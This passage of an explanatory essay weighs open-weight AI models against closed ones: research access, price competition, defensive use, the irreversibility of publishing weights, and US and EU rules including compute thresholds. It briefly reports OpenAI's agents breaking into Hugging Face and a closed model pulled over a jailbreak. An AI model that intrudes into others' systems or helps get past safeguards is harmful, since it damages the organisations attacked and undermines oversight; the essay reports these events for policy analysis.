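Much of what researchers know about robustness comes from studying open-weight models. Without them, O'Brien and Hossain and their colleagues could not have studied retraining, and outsiders would have to rely on what closed companies report about their own safeguards. AISI warns about the risks of open models but also uses them in its own safety research. It notes that customers can run them without sending data to a provider, and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Both are advantages for a bank or hospital that would otherwise have to let a developer store its conversations.

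Open models also create competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that many companies can host the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. The think tank proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. It admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

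One argument for open-weight models is that they help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face recently used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Defenders also need help with work that looks like hacking, and closed models may refuse to give it.

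Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this claim is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware group can. He argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. The Hugging Face case doesn't contradict him, because it shows the value of a model that was already public and provides little evidence about whether publishing a more dangerous one would help defenders more than attackers.

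The main argument for limiting open-weight releases is that nobody can reverse them. If a closed developer misjudges a risk, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes weights has to be right beforehand about everything anyone might do with them. Researchers and customers go without the model while a developer waits, but the developer can end the wait at any time.

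These arguments are compatible with publishing some models and holding back others. In biology, a developer could publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material and keep the full version behind access controls. In hacking, where the knowledge is harder to remove, the developer would have to judge whether to publish the model as a whole, and perhaps wait until defenders had used a closed model of similar ability.

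### Rules in the United States and the European Union

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the voluntary review of advanced models the US government was planning in August 2026 would leave out lower-cost open models. Two months earlier, the government had forced a closed model off the market over one narrow jailbreak. Treating open models more leniently makes some sense if they are much weaker. But with open models four to seven months behind closed ones, a closed model that worried the government in June could have an exempt open equivalent by the following January.

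Officials have been more concerned about dependence on China. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the developers. Disclosure might persuade some companies to switch, but it would have no effect on a criminal who downloads the same model.

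Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The leading open models in AISI's tests were Chinese, so limits on American developers alone would do little to reduce what attackers can download.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", in which case they must also test it against adversaries and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all leading open models when they came out, used about half that amount. The European Commission can also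 designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but if it does so after the developer has published the weights, the copies people have already downloaded will not change.
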